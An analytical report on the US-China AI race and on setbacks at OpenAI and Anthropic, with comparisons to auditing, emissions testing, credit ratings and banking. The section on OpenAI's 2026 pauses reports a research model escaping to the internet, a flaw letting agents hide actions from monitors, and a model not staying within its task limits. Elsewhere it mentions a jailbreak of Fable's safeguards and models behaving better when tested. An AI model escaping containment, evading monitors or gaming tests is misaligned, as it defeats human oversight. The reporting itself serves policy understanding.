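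ChinaTalk replies that Chinese developers probably wouldn't keep going at the same speed. The table, which shows why this matters, starts with China 6.5 months behind and measures both countries' speed against America's present pace. China has stayed roughly half a year behind, so it is now moving at about that pace too.

| American pace | Chinese pace | Time until China catches up |
| --- | --- | --- |
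| 75% | 100% | 26 months |
| 50% | 100% | 13 months |
| 50% | 75% | 26 months |
| 50% | 50% | Never |
| 0% | 50% | 13 months |

In the first of two kinds of slowdown that ChinaTalk considers, American rules limit computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. These limits would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. If each doubling of computing power adds three months to the lead, as estimated, halving America's computing power would cut the present lead by about half.

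American developers could instead keep building models but test them for longer before release. Suppose learning from American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American developers delay every release by an extra six months. Chinese developers would then get the models they learn from six months later, so the true gap might hardly change. But it could look smaller to the public, because the best American models would be unreleased.

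ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its developers without waiting for an agreement with China. That conclusion is less convincing if regulation stops American development completely or for a long time. Even at half their present speed, Chinese developers would catch up with a stationary frontier in about a year. They could also use AI to speed up their own research while American rules prevented American companies from doing so, which could raise China's pace above its present level.

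*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* offers a different reply to Trump, pointing out that being overtaken is only one of the dangers. A race could also start a war or end with people losing control of AI, and a lead over China would not protect Americans if they lost control of their own system.

### A negotiated freeze

Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, wants the United States and China to negotiate a freeze. According to NPR, both would stop training and releasing new models until they could ensure that leading AI systems would not overtake human control. Since the freeze would apply to both, neither would fall behind the other by obeying it.

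The strongest objection to an agreement with China is that either side might cheat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours cooperation but wants any agreement to have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating would not threaten a country's military survival. A limited agreement would be easier to reach but would let much of the race continue.

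China might also refuse a freeze that left it half a year behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chinese leaders would find a freeze more attractive if they thought the gap was about to widen, or if they feared losing control of AI more than staying behind.

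### Whether talk of a race creates one

In August 2024 the magazine Palladium argued that American developers and investors were helping to create the rivalry they described. Chinese leaders hear these claims too, and if they come to believe that the loser of an AI race will be permanently subordinate to the winner, they have a strong reason to speed up. Americans can then cite that response as proof of the threat. Palladium also saw a commercial motive, since a company that presents Chinese AI as a national threat can hope for government support and lighter regulation.

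The best reply is that the rivalry now goes well beyond rhetoric. The United States restricts chip sales, China is building its own chips, and Chinese developers would compete for customers whatever American executives said. The commercial motive also explains less than it did in 2024. Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all now say they support slowing down, and the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*, is Trump's.

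Palladium's warning still has some merit, though. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If that is right, threatening language could make the race more intense than it is now.

### China's own reasons for caution

China's chip orders are some of the best evidence that it isn't racing as fast as it can. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while China tries to develop its own chips, which he thinks are many years behind. A government determined to catch up as fast as possible would probably want every chip it could get. But Beijing may be avoiding dependence on a supplier that Washington could cut off, so the low orders are evidence of patience more than of concern about safety.

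President Xi Jinping told Trump in November 2026 that their countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi had said in July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He was also promoting open-source AI, which helps Chinese companies win users abroad, so these statements don't show how much speed China would give up for safety. Still, the Chinese government works hard to control information, so it has an obvious reason to fear AI that is beyond anyone's control.

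Much less is known about Chinese developers' own views. They publish few safety tests, and shortages of chips and money seem to limit them more than caution does. Being behind also protects them to some extent, because American developers usually encounter new dangers first. A Chinese company that took the lead after the American companies stopped would lose that protection.

### The US–China dialogue

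At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials said such talks could teach Washington about China's progress and weaknesses. On 25 September, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's version of the text is very similar but calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both governments expected the next exchange by the end of November.

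Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China would share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

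Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the written statements after the meeting did not mention this. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would check compliance. At the summit, Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

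As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced that the November exchange took place or that the incident channel is open. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

The dialogue doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, so it doesn't answer Trump's objection to a slowdown. It could help if an accident brought down an American developer. If one of the company's models escaped and broke into Chinese computers, for example, a quick alert could help persuade Beijing that this wasn't a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share.

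### What evidence would support each claim

If the claim about one company is right, the fall of a leading American developer would cause a lasting change in the gap between the best remaining American model and the best Chinese one. If the gap shrank by several months and stayed that small after the surviving American developers released their next models, that would support the claim. A reduction of a few weeks would not, because removing the top model from the list would probably shrink the gap by about that much.

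Observers could test the claim about all American companies by tracking how fast Chinese models improved during a general American slowdown. If Chinese models kept improving at their present rate for a year, that would be strong evidence for Trump's view, while a slowdown in China too would support ChinaTalk's. Observers would also need to know how good the unreleased American models were, since a delay in releases alone could make China appear to be catching up.

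Some evidence of how an American slowdown would affect China may emerge even if no slowdown happens. Ahmed estimates that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as American developers defend their models against distillation and the US government restricts access to rented chips. If the gap widens because distillation has become harder, Chinese developers must have relied heavily on American models, and an American slowdown would slow them too. A gap that widens because they have lost access to chips would be much weaker evidence about the effects of a slowdown. The two restrictions have tightened at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell their effects apart.

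## Cases in which a leading AI developer was weakened

OpenAI and Anthropic are both still at the frontier, but each has lost something it depended on. OpenAI lost its chief executive for five days in 2023 and twice stopped part of its training in 2026. Also in 2026, Anthropic lost the American military as a customer and had to withdraw its two newest models for 19 days. These episodes can be compared by what the company lost, who gained it, whether rivals slowed down or sped up, and how long the effect lasted.

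### OpenAI without its chief executive

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. Brockman and the head of research resigned that day. By Monday nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, as Lazzaro (2023) reported in *Upended overnight, the red-hot generative AI market is suddenly up for grabs*.

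Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board, and its executives heard about Altman's dismissal only 10 to 15 minutes before he did. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them on Monday morning. GeekWire, a technology news site, reconstructed these events from exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk's side chose the exhibits, so they may leave out documents that favour the defendants, but they include the executives' own messages.

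*A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) announced on the Sunday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. The employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees" (quoted in Fox Business, *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*).

Microsoft put the cost of hiring almost all of OpenAI's staff at about $25 billion, a figure Nadella repeated at the trial in 2026, according to The American Bazaar. That is about $32 million per employee, mostly to replace the OpenAI shares they would have given up. The total was less than a third of OpenAI's value, which was $86 billion at the price investors were about to pay for its shares.

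Semafor reported that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft prevented it from taking its technology to any of the few other cloud companies big enough to train large AI models. Much of Microsoft's investment consisted of credits for its own cloud, and Microsoft also had the right to use what OpenAI had built. Business Insider reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told New York magazine that customers need not worry "if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow", because Microsoft could carry on the work alone.

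If the staff had left, Microsoft would therefore have become OpenAI's successor, with the same researchers, chips and technology. OpenAI would have kept its name and model weights but had almost no one to develop them, and it could have used its computing credits only at Microsoft, its new competitor. The number of frontier developers would have stayed about the same.

Some of the staff might not have gone to Microsoft, however. Signing the letter did not commit them to anything, and they had a financial reason to want Altman back, since the planned share sale was in doubt without him. Lazzaro reported that two rival start-ups, Cohere and Adept, tried to hire OpenAI's researchers and that Google DeepMind received more applications than usual. Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's employees to "go to our competition", and he made his offer partly to prevent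 that.

OpenAI's board saw Anthropic as a possible successor and approached Dario Amodei about a potential merger, but he refused to negotiate. A merger would have roughly matched the promise in OpenAI's charter to join a careful rival. It probably wouldn't have worked, because the board couldn't make OpenAI's researchers move to Anthropic and couldn't transfer access to Microsoft's chips.

### What customers and rivals did in 2023

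Customers began looking for alternatives over the same weekend. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, wrote that more than 100 of them contacted Anthropic, while others approached Cohere and Google's cloud business. Many also considered buying OpenAI's models through Microsoft instead. Most of these customers had no reason to go beyond enquiries once Altman returned.

Doug Merritt, who ran the networking company Aviatrix, told the Wall Street Journal in January 2024 that his company was still using ChatGPT, and that he was more comfortable because Aviatrix also used other companies' models. Aviatrix reprinted the article as *OpenAI Turmoil Pushes Customers to Diversify*. Customers may have learned from the crisis at OpenAI not to depend on one supplier, but it came too early to explain much of Anthropic's later growth.

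There is little sign that rivals developed their models faster. Anthropic released Claude 2.1 on 21 November, while OpenAI's future was still uncertain, but four days is too short to train and test a model, so the work must have begun before the crisis. The investor Tunguz expected Anthropic and others to compete more aggressively and thought some of OpenAI's revenue would move to Microsoft, but this forecast was for a longer crisis than the one that followed.

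OpenAI might have slowed down if the board had won. Chatham House noted in *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands of a select few* (2023) that Emmett Shear, the board's interim chief executive, had spoken about slowing AI development. But OpenAI would have had few employees left, and most of its former researchers would have been working at Microsoft. In fact, the only clear delay was to OpenAI's online store for custom chatbots.

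Altman was back within five days, but the change to the board lasted much longer. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left, and Microsoft's executives vetted possible replacements by text message and rejected some. The next board that considered stopping OpenAI would know that the staff could leave for a company with the chips, technology and money to employ them.

### The Pentagon drops Anthropic

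In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. It was the first frontier developer to put its models on the military's classified networks. The department wanted the right to "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the talks broke down.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that on 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

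The Pentagon's ban is narrower than the announcement suggested. Thubron explains in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that contractors must certify that they don't use Claude in military work, but may use it for other projects. Other federal agencies could still buy Claude.

The department had a replacement supplier the day after the announcement, when OpenAI signed its deal, but it allowed about six months to remove Claude from its systems.

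Whether the replacement was worse for safety depends on the terms of OpenAI's contract. If it allows the two uses that Anthropic ruled out, this is a clear example of replaceability. If it rules them out too, the military changed suppliers without getting what it had asked for. The effect on safety would also depend on how well OpenAI could enforce any limits on a classified network, where outsiders can't see how the military uses the models.

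### Two courts, two answers

The government relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one of the designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The law behind it defines such a risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that this didn't cover a company openly enforcing the limits in its contract. She wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, an American news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

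The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. It first refused to suspend the ban during the case, reasoning that Anthropic's likely losses were mainly financial and that the country was in an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the ban by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

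The second law covers anyone who may "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives made no difference. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The majority's reading could also affect Anthropic's rivals, since every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. A developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to train its models to refuse less, or at least to clear the refusals with the Pentagon first. Excluding one company could make the remaining ones less restrictive without making them faster.

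### The effect on Anthropic's sales

The lost $200 million contract was tiny compared with Anthropic's other business. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic takes in that much in little more than a day. Bove (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts, but private customers clearly brought in far more.

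Too few of those customers left to show up in the totals. In April, a month after the formal ban, Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's business clients. In May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

Anthropic might have grown even faster without the ban. A defence contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude entirely than to keep it out of its military projects, and the lost sales would not show in the overall growth of a company that grew twelvefold in a year. Estimating these losses would require comparing defence contractors with similar firms that do no military work. The ban would have been a much greater threat to a company that was growing more slowly or sold mostly to governments.

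The dispute gave rivals little reason to speed up or slow down development, because it was about how the military could use existing models, and the money involved would hardly pay for a new one. This case has lasted the longest of the four, because the ban was still in force after the September ruling, when Anthropic said it was considering further appeals.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

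Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and was given only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

Three days later, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide.

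Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had gotten past Fable's safeguards and made it identify weaknesses in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

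If so, customers who switched to GPT-5.5 would have been using a model with the same abilities that worried the government. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government had some reason to treat Fable differently. Anthropic describes the underlying model as better than any other at finding and exploiting weaknesses, so a more serious bypass of its safeguards could have given attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere.

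The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

### Why rivals gained little from Fable's absence

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, including Opus 4.8, its previous flagship. Customers had used Fable for only three days, so few could have rebuilt their systems around it. For most, the easiest substitute was the Anthropic model they had been using the week before, which required no new contract and little testing.

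Researchers signed open letters calling for Fable's return, and on 18 June members of both parties in the House of Representatives wrote to demand the legal basis for the order, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

Customers still wanted to use Fable when it came back. Anthropic had planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions after a week and charge for it separately. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the change until 12 July after users complained. People who had permanently switched to a rival would have had little reason to complain.

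The return was less smooth for business customers. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) warned that they shouldn't expect things to go back to normal, since Fable would return later on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds and came with new safeguards. These block the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but they also interrupt harmless programming work more often. A careful developer can therefore lose customers even after a government has let it back into the market.

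Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the companies best placed to benefit, but they began working with Anthropic on a common way to score such failures. Under the draft, a failure's score depends on how much extra ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. All three companies sell Anthropic's models through their clouds, so they stood to lose income from another suspension. They also had reason to fear that the next order would target one of their own models.

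The suspension lasted less than three weeks. To end it, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and computing power for the tests. These commitments had no end date, and if only Anthropic makes them, its releases may take longer than its rivals'. Anthropic asked for the same rules to apply to every frontier developer.

A longer order could have done much more damage, because Anthropic's foreign researchers couldn't legally use the company's best model, and AI developers increasingly rely on their newest models to build the next ones. A government can therefore slow a developer's research without taking away its chips or staff.

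### OpenAI pauses its training

The pauses of 2026 are the nearest real examples of unilateral restraint. They followed incidents in which OpenAI's models got into outside computer systems.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. This stage of training prepares a model for release by having it practise tasks and rewarding whatever works. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

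OpenAI's second pause was broader, covering training and internal use of its most capable models. A research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which would mean OpenAI waited 18 days before stopping. Reports from September put the escape on the 20th, so 2 September is probably a mistake.

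During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and several routes to the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access during frontier training. Some of this work also helped outsiders, because one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's computers.

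OpenAI's fixes still need checking. On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

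In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 17 November, so the public waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

### What the other developers did meanwhile

Anthropic also paused some of its work. On 31 August it said that it had halted computer-security tests run with outside companies and had stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By then it had had its own incidents and may have been reacting to those rather than to OpenAI, so the fact that both companies slowed down in the same month doesn't show that one company's restraint led to the other's.

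Meta was less willing to slow down. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole had no need to, although he said Meta had delayed a Muse model because of safety and security concerns.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, both around the time of OpenAI's second pause. The dates don't support the conclusion that either company took advantage of OpenAI's absence. Opus 5.5 was already on sale when OpenAI disclosed the pause around 25 September. Argon came out a few days after the disclosure, but Google must have been working on it for months and could at most have brought the launch forward a little. Google also gave only a limited group of users access at first, which would have made it harder to win over OpenAI's customers.

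Rivals could have responded in ways that are harder to see, such as moving chips from serving customers to research. To detect this, outsiders would need weekly figures on how each developer used its computing power, which no developer publishes.

The capability scores can't settle the matter either. At its usual rate, the top score on Epoch's index would have risen by about one point in the 25 days that the two pauses lasted. That is well within the margin of error, so the index might not have shown a change even if every developer had stopped completely.

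If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 in October, Anthropic's brief lead in November might have been smaller or might not have existed. But the leading developer changes so often that Anthropic's lead needs no special explanation.

These pauses are also a poor test of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' prediction that rivals slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution. OpenAI made no such commitment and planned to resume as soon as it trusted its safeguards. It restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. A rival that had paused in response and waited for public news would have stayed idle three weeks longer than OpenAI. Such delays make cooperation harder in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

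### The cases side by side

| Case | What the company lost | Who gained | What rivals did | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Its chief executive, and nearly its staff | Microsoft would have gained most; Anthropic received enquiries | Recruited harder, with no clear change in development | Five days, but the new board stayed |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Military work | OpenAI | No clear change in pace | Still in force after the September ruling |
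| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Its two newest models | Probably no rival by much, since Anthropic's older models stayed on sale | Three cloud companies helped to draft a common standard | 19 days, but the promises to the government continue |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | About 25 days of some training, and one release | No clear winner | Anthropic paused some work; Anthropic and Google released models | Two weeks, then 11 days; the next release came two to seven weeks late |

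All four cases are limited as evidence because the company survived each time, and most people could see that it probably would. While Fable was suspended, prediction markets put the chance that it would return in the United States by 1 July at roughly 58 to 67 per cent. Customers who expect a model back within weeks have little reason to rebuild their systems around another one, and a rival has little reason to hire staff or rent chips to serve them. If the same customers believed that Anthropic was permanently gone, they would start moving at once and rivals would expand to serve them.

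The companies also kept nearly everything that a successor would want. No data centre changed hands, no court sold model weights, and OpenAI's researchers stayed at the company. The 2023 crisis came closest to a full displacement, because Microsoft had calculated the cost of hiring the staff and prepared a company to employ them. Even so, the crisis shows only what Microsoft planned, and nobody knows how many of the 770 would have joined.

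## Evidence from other industries

OpenAI and Anthropic survived their crises, but Arthur Andersen, the fourth-largest accounting firm in the United States, did not. On 7 March 2002 a federal grand jury indicted it for destroying evidence about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed the year before. By the end of 2002 Andersen had stopped auditing. Its fall is a good case for studying where a leader's business goes. Studies of garages, rating agencies, banks and airlines offer evidence on whether competition or money trouble makes firms less careful.

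### Where Andersen's clients went

Andersen audited about 2,400 American public companies when the grand jury indicted it. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the investigative office of the US Congress, followed 1,085 of its clients that changed auditor between October 2001 and the end of 2002. The four large firms that remained (Deloitte & Touche, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) took on 87 per cent of these clients, or 98 per cent measured by the clients' assets.

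| Client's assets | Clients that switched | Share going to the four large firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than $5 billion | 86 | 99% |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 185 | 97% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 116 | 96% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 317 | 92% |
| Less than $100 million | 381 | 71% |

The other 147 clients went to 52 smaller firms, none of which grew large enough to replace Andersen. Grant Thornton, the largest of these firms, gained 45 clients, but its 2002 US revenue was only an eighth of that of KPMG, the smallest of the Big Four.

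Diversion ratios based on client counts would be misleading here because average client size differed between the firms. Ernst & Young gained the most clients, with average assets of $1.5 billion. PricewaterhouseCoopers gained the fewest, 159, but those clients had average assets of $3.9 billion.

Andersen's partners and staff left in large numbers too. Many joined the same four firms, sometimes a whole office at a time. In most of the industries where Andersen had been strong, GAO found about as many auditors with the right expertise as before, because the four firms had expanded there. The effect on audit quality depends on whether Andersen's problems came from its management and ended with the firm, or came from the habits of its auditors, who took those habits to their new jobs.

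### Fees, quality and the fear of losing another

It is hard to tell whether auditing got better or worse. Adjusted for inflation, audit fees stayed flat or fell slightly between 1989 and the mid-1990s, even though mergers in 1989 had cut the number of large firms from eight to six. Fees began to rise in the late 1990s, before Andersen collapsed. GAO could not tie either change to concentration, and it found no research that linked concentration to audit quality.

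The political response makes the effect of Andersen's fall even harder to isolate. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a regulator for auditors and led to tighter limits on the consulting they could sell to companies they audited. Consulting had grown from 11 per cent of the large firms' revenue in 1975 to 45 per cent in 1998, so an auditor that upset a client could lose much more than the audit fee. If audits improved after 2002, the new law is at least as good an explanation as the loss of a competitor.

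Six years later, GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) still found no need for immediate action. It found no immediate threat to competition on fees, according to Treasury & Risk's *GAO Says Four Accounting Firms Is Enough* (2008). But 82 per cent of large companies said they had three or fewer auditors to choose from, and about 60 per cent thought there was too little competition.

Companies often had fewer than four firms to choose from, because an auditor may not be independent of a company that buys other services from it. The firms also specialised, and in 2002 only 16 of 49 industries had all four auditing at least a tenth of the industry's assets. Accounting Today's *An Uncertain, and Scary Future* reports that 88 per cent of the companies GAO surveyed would not consider an auditor outside the four. In a follow-up report, GAO (2003) noted that some large companies feared further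 consolidation. GAO had also simulated mergers among the smaller firms and found that even the merged firms would usually lack the resources to compete for large clients. A second collapse would therefore have left three large firms, with no smaller firm ready to replace the one that was lost.

In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction, too late to revive the firm. The same year KPMG admitted that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters, and prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of taking the firm to trial. The loss of Andersen probably made the remaining firms harder to punish.

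AI resembles auditing in that careless work mostly hurts outsiders, such as investors in an audited company, who cannot easily see how careful the firm was. But the law requires public companies to have an audit, so Andersen's clients had to go to another firm, whereas an AI developer's customers could run an open-weight model or use less AI. Auditing also changes slowly, which protects its leaders. Anthropic went from its founding to the front of its industry in about five years, so a displaced AI leader's place might not stay empty for as long as Andersen's has.

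### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State relies on private garages to test cars' emissions. Drivers want their cars to pass and garages want the drivers' repair business, but the pollution from cars that wrongly pass harms other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010 to examine whether garages passed more cars when they had more rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks.

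Garages with more rivals passed slightly more cars. About 93 per cent of cars passed, and each additional rival raised that rate by 0.07 percentage points, which amounts to passing one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The effect was about 0.09 points after the researchers allowed for mileage, model, age and neighbourhood.

Two comparisons suggest that garages were cheating to keep customers. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when there were more test facilities nearby. For cars built before 2001, whose faults mechanics could more easily hide by clearing the car's computer, each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points. The effect was close to zero for newer cars, which faced a stricter rule. Making a test hard to cheat can apparently remove most of the harm from competition.

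Newcomers matter here because one might replace a displaced leader. Each extra rival raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 points, four times the effect on an established garage. Bennett and colleagues conclude that entrants lead the "race to the bottom". However, a new garage with no rivals passed about one percentage point fewer cars than an established one. These figures imply that new garages were more lenient than established ones only if they had at least five rivals nearby, and only 6 per cent of all garages did. New garages seem to have started out strict and become more lenient where they had to compete for customers.

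The first rival had about three times the average effect, and additional rivals had smaller effects. If AI worked the same way, going from two developers to one would change behaviour far more than going from six to five.

New York also fixes the price of a test, so a garage can't attract drivers with a discount. That may make leniency more tempting for garages than for an AI developer, which can cut its prices. But carmakers can also cut prices, and Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that found more emissions cheating among them where competition was fiercer. The researchers needed measurements from real driving because Volkswagen had installed devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the car ran. Some AI models also behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

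The garages are a good analogy for AI misuse, because a customer who wants a model that refuses less can look for another supplier, and outsiders bear the harm. The analogy is weaker for ordinary reliability, because a driver loses nothing from a lenient test, whereas an unreliable AI model can delete its user's files. New York's regulator carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and suspended or revoked 175 licences, but garages still cheated, and AI developers are inspected much less.

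### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the grade and wants a high one, while investors want an accurate one. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the business until Fitch grew into a serious rival. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used those differences to study how the two older agencies reacted.

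Moody's and S&P's ratings rose as Fitch's market share grew. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same firms over time and controlled for changes in the firms' accounts, the figure fell to about one in nine, and the evidence was weaker.

The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, where Fitch's share was small, firms with low ("speculative") grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with high ("investment") grades, compared with only 2.2 times where its share was large. One explanation is that an honest grade may lose an agency business today but protects its reputation, and so its future profits. If a new rival is going to take some of those profits anyway, the agency has less reason to grade honestly.

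Becker and Milbourn argue that hard-to-predict defaults do not explain their result, because firms' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew faster. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), a later re-examination, controlled for hidden differences between industries and did not find that Fitch's growth had inflated ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government ratings, found that competition weakened any tendency to inflate them. The ratings evidence is therefore less secure than the evidence from garages.

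Neither the garage study nor the Fitch study measured what happened when a competitor left. If Fitch had closed, Moody's and Standard & Poor's might well have kept their looser standards, because borrowers had become used to them.

Defaults are rare and often come years after the rating, so a careless rating agency can keep its good reputation for a long time. The same is true of a developer that neglects catastrophic risks. But rating agencies judge other companies for a fee, which makes them more like the outside firms that test AI models than like the developers. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, more competition among evaluators could make the tests more lenient.

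### Two views from banking

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks take more risk. Michael Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that profits protected from competition discourage risk-taking, because a bank that fails loses its future profits. He found that American banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer.

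Suppose a bank can earn 5 safely or take a gamble that has an even chance of earning 20 and otherwise bankrupts it. Its depositors are insured, so if the gamble fails, its owners lose only the bank's future profits, V. The safe choice is worth 5 + V to them, and the gamble is worth 10 + V/2. They will play safe if V is at least 10. If new competitors reduce V from 12 to 8, they will gamble.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò reached the opposite conclusion in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) by looking at borrowers. A bank with little competition charges more for loans, and borrowers who owe more take bigger risks.

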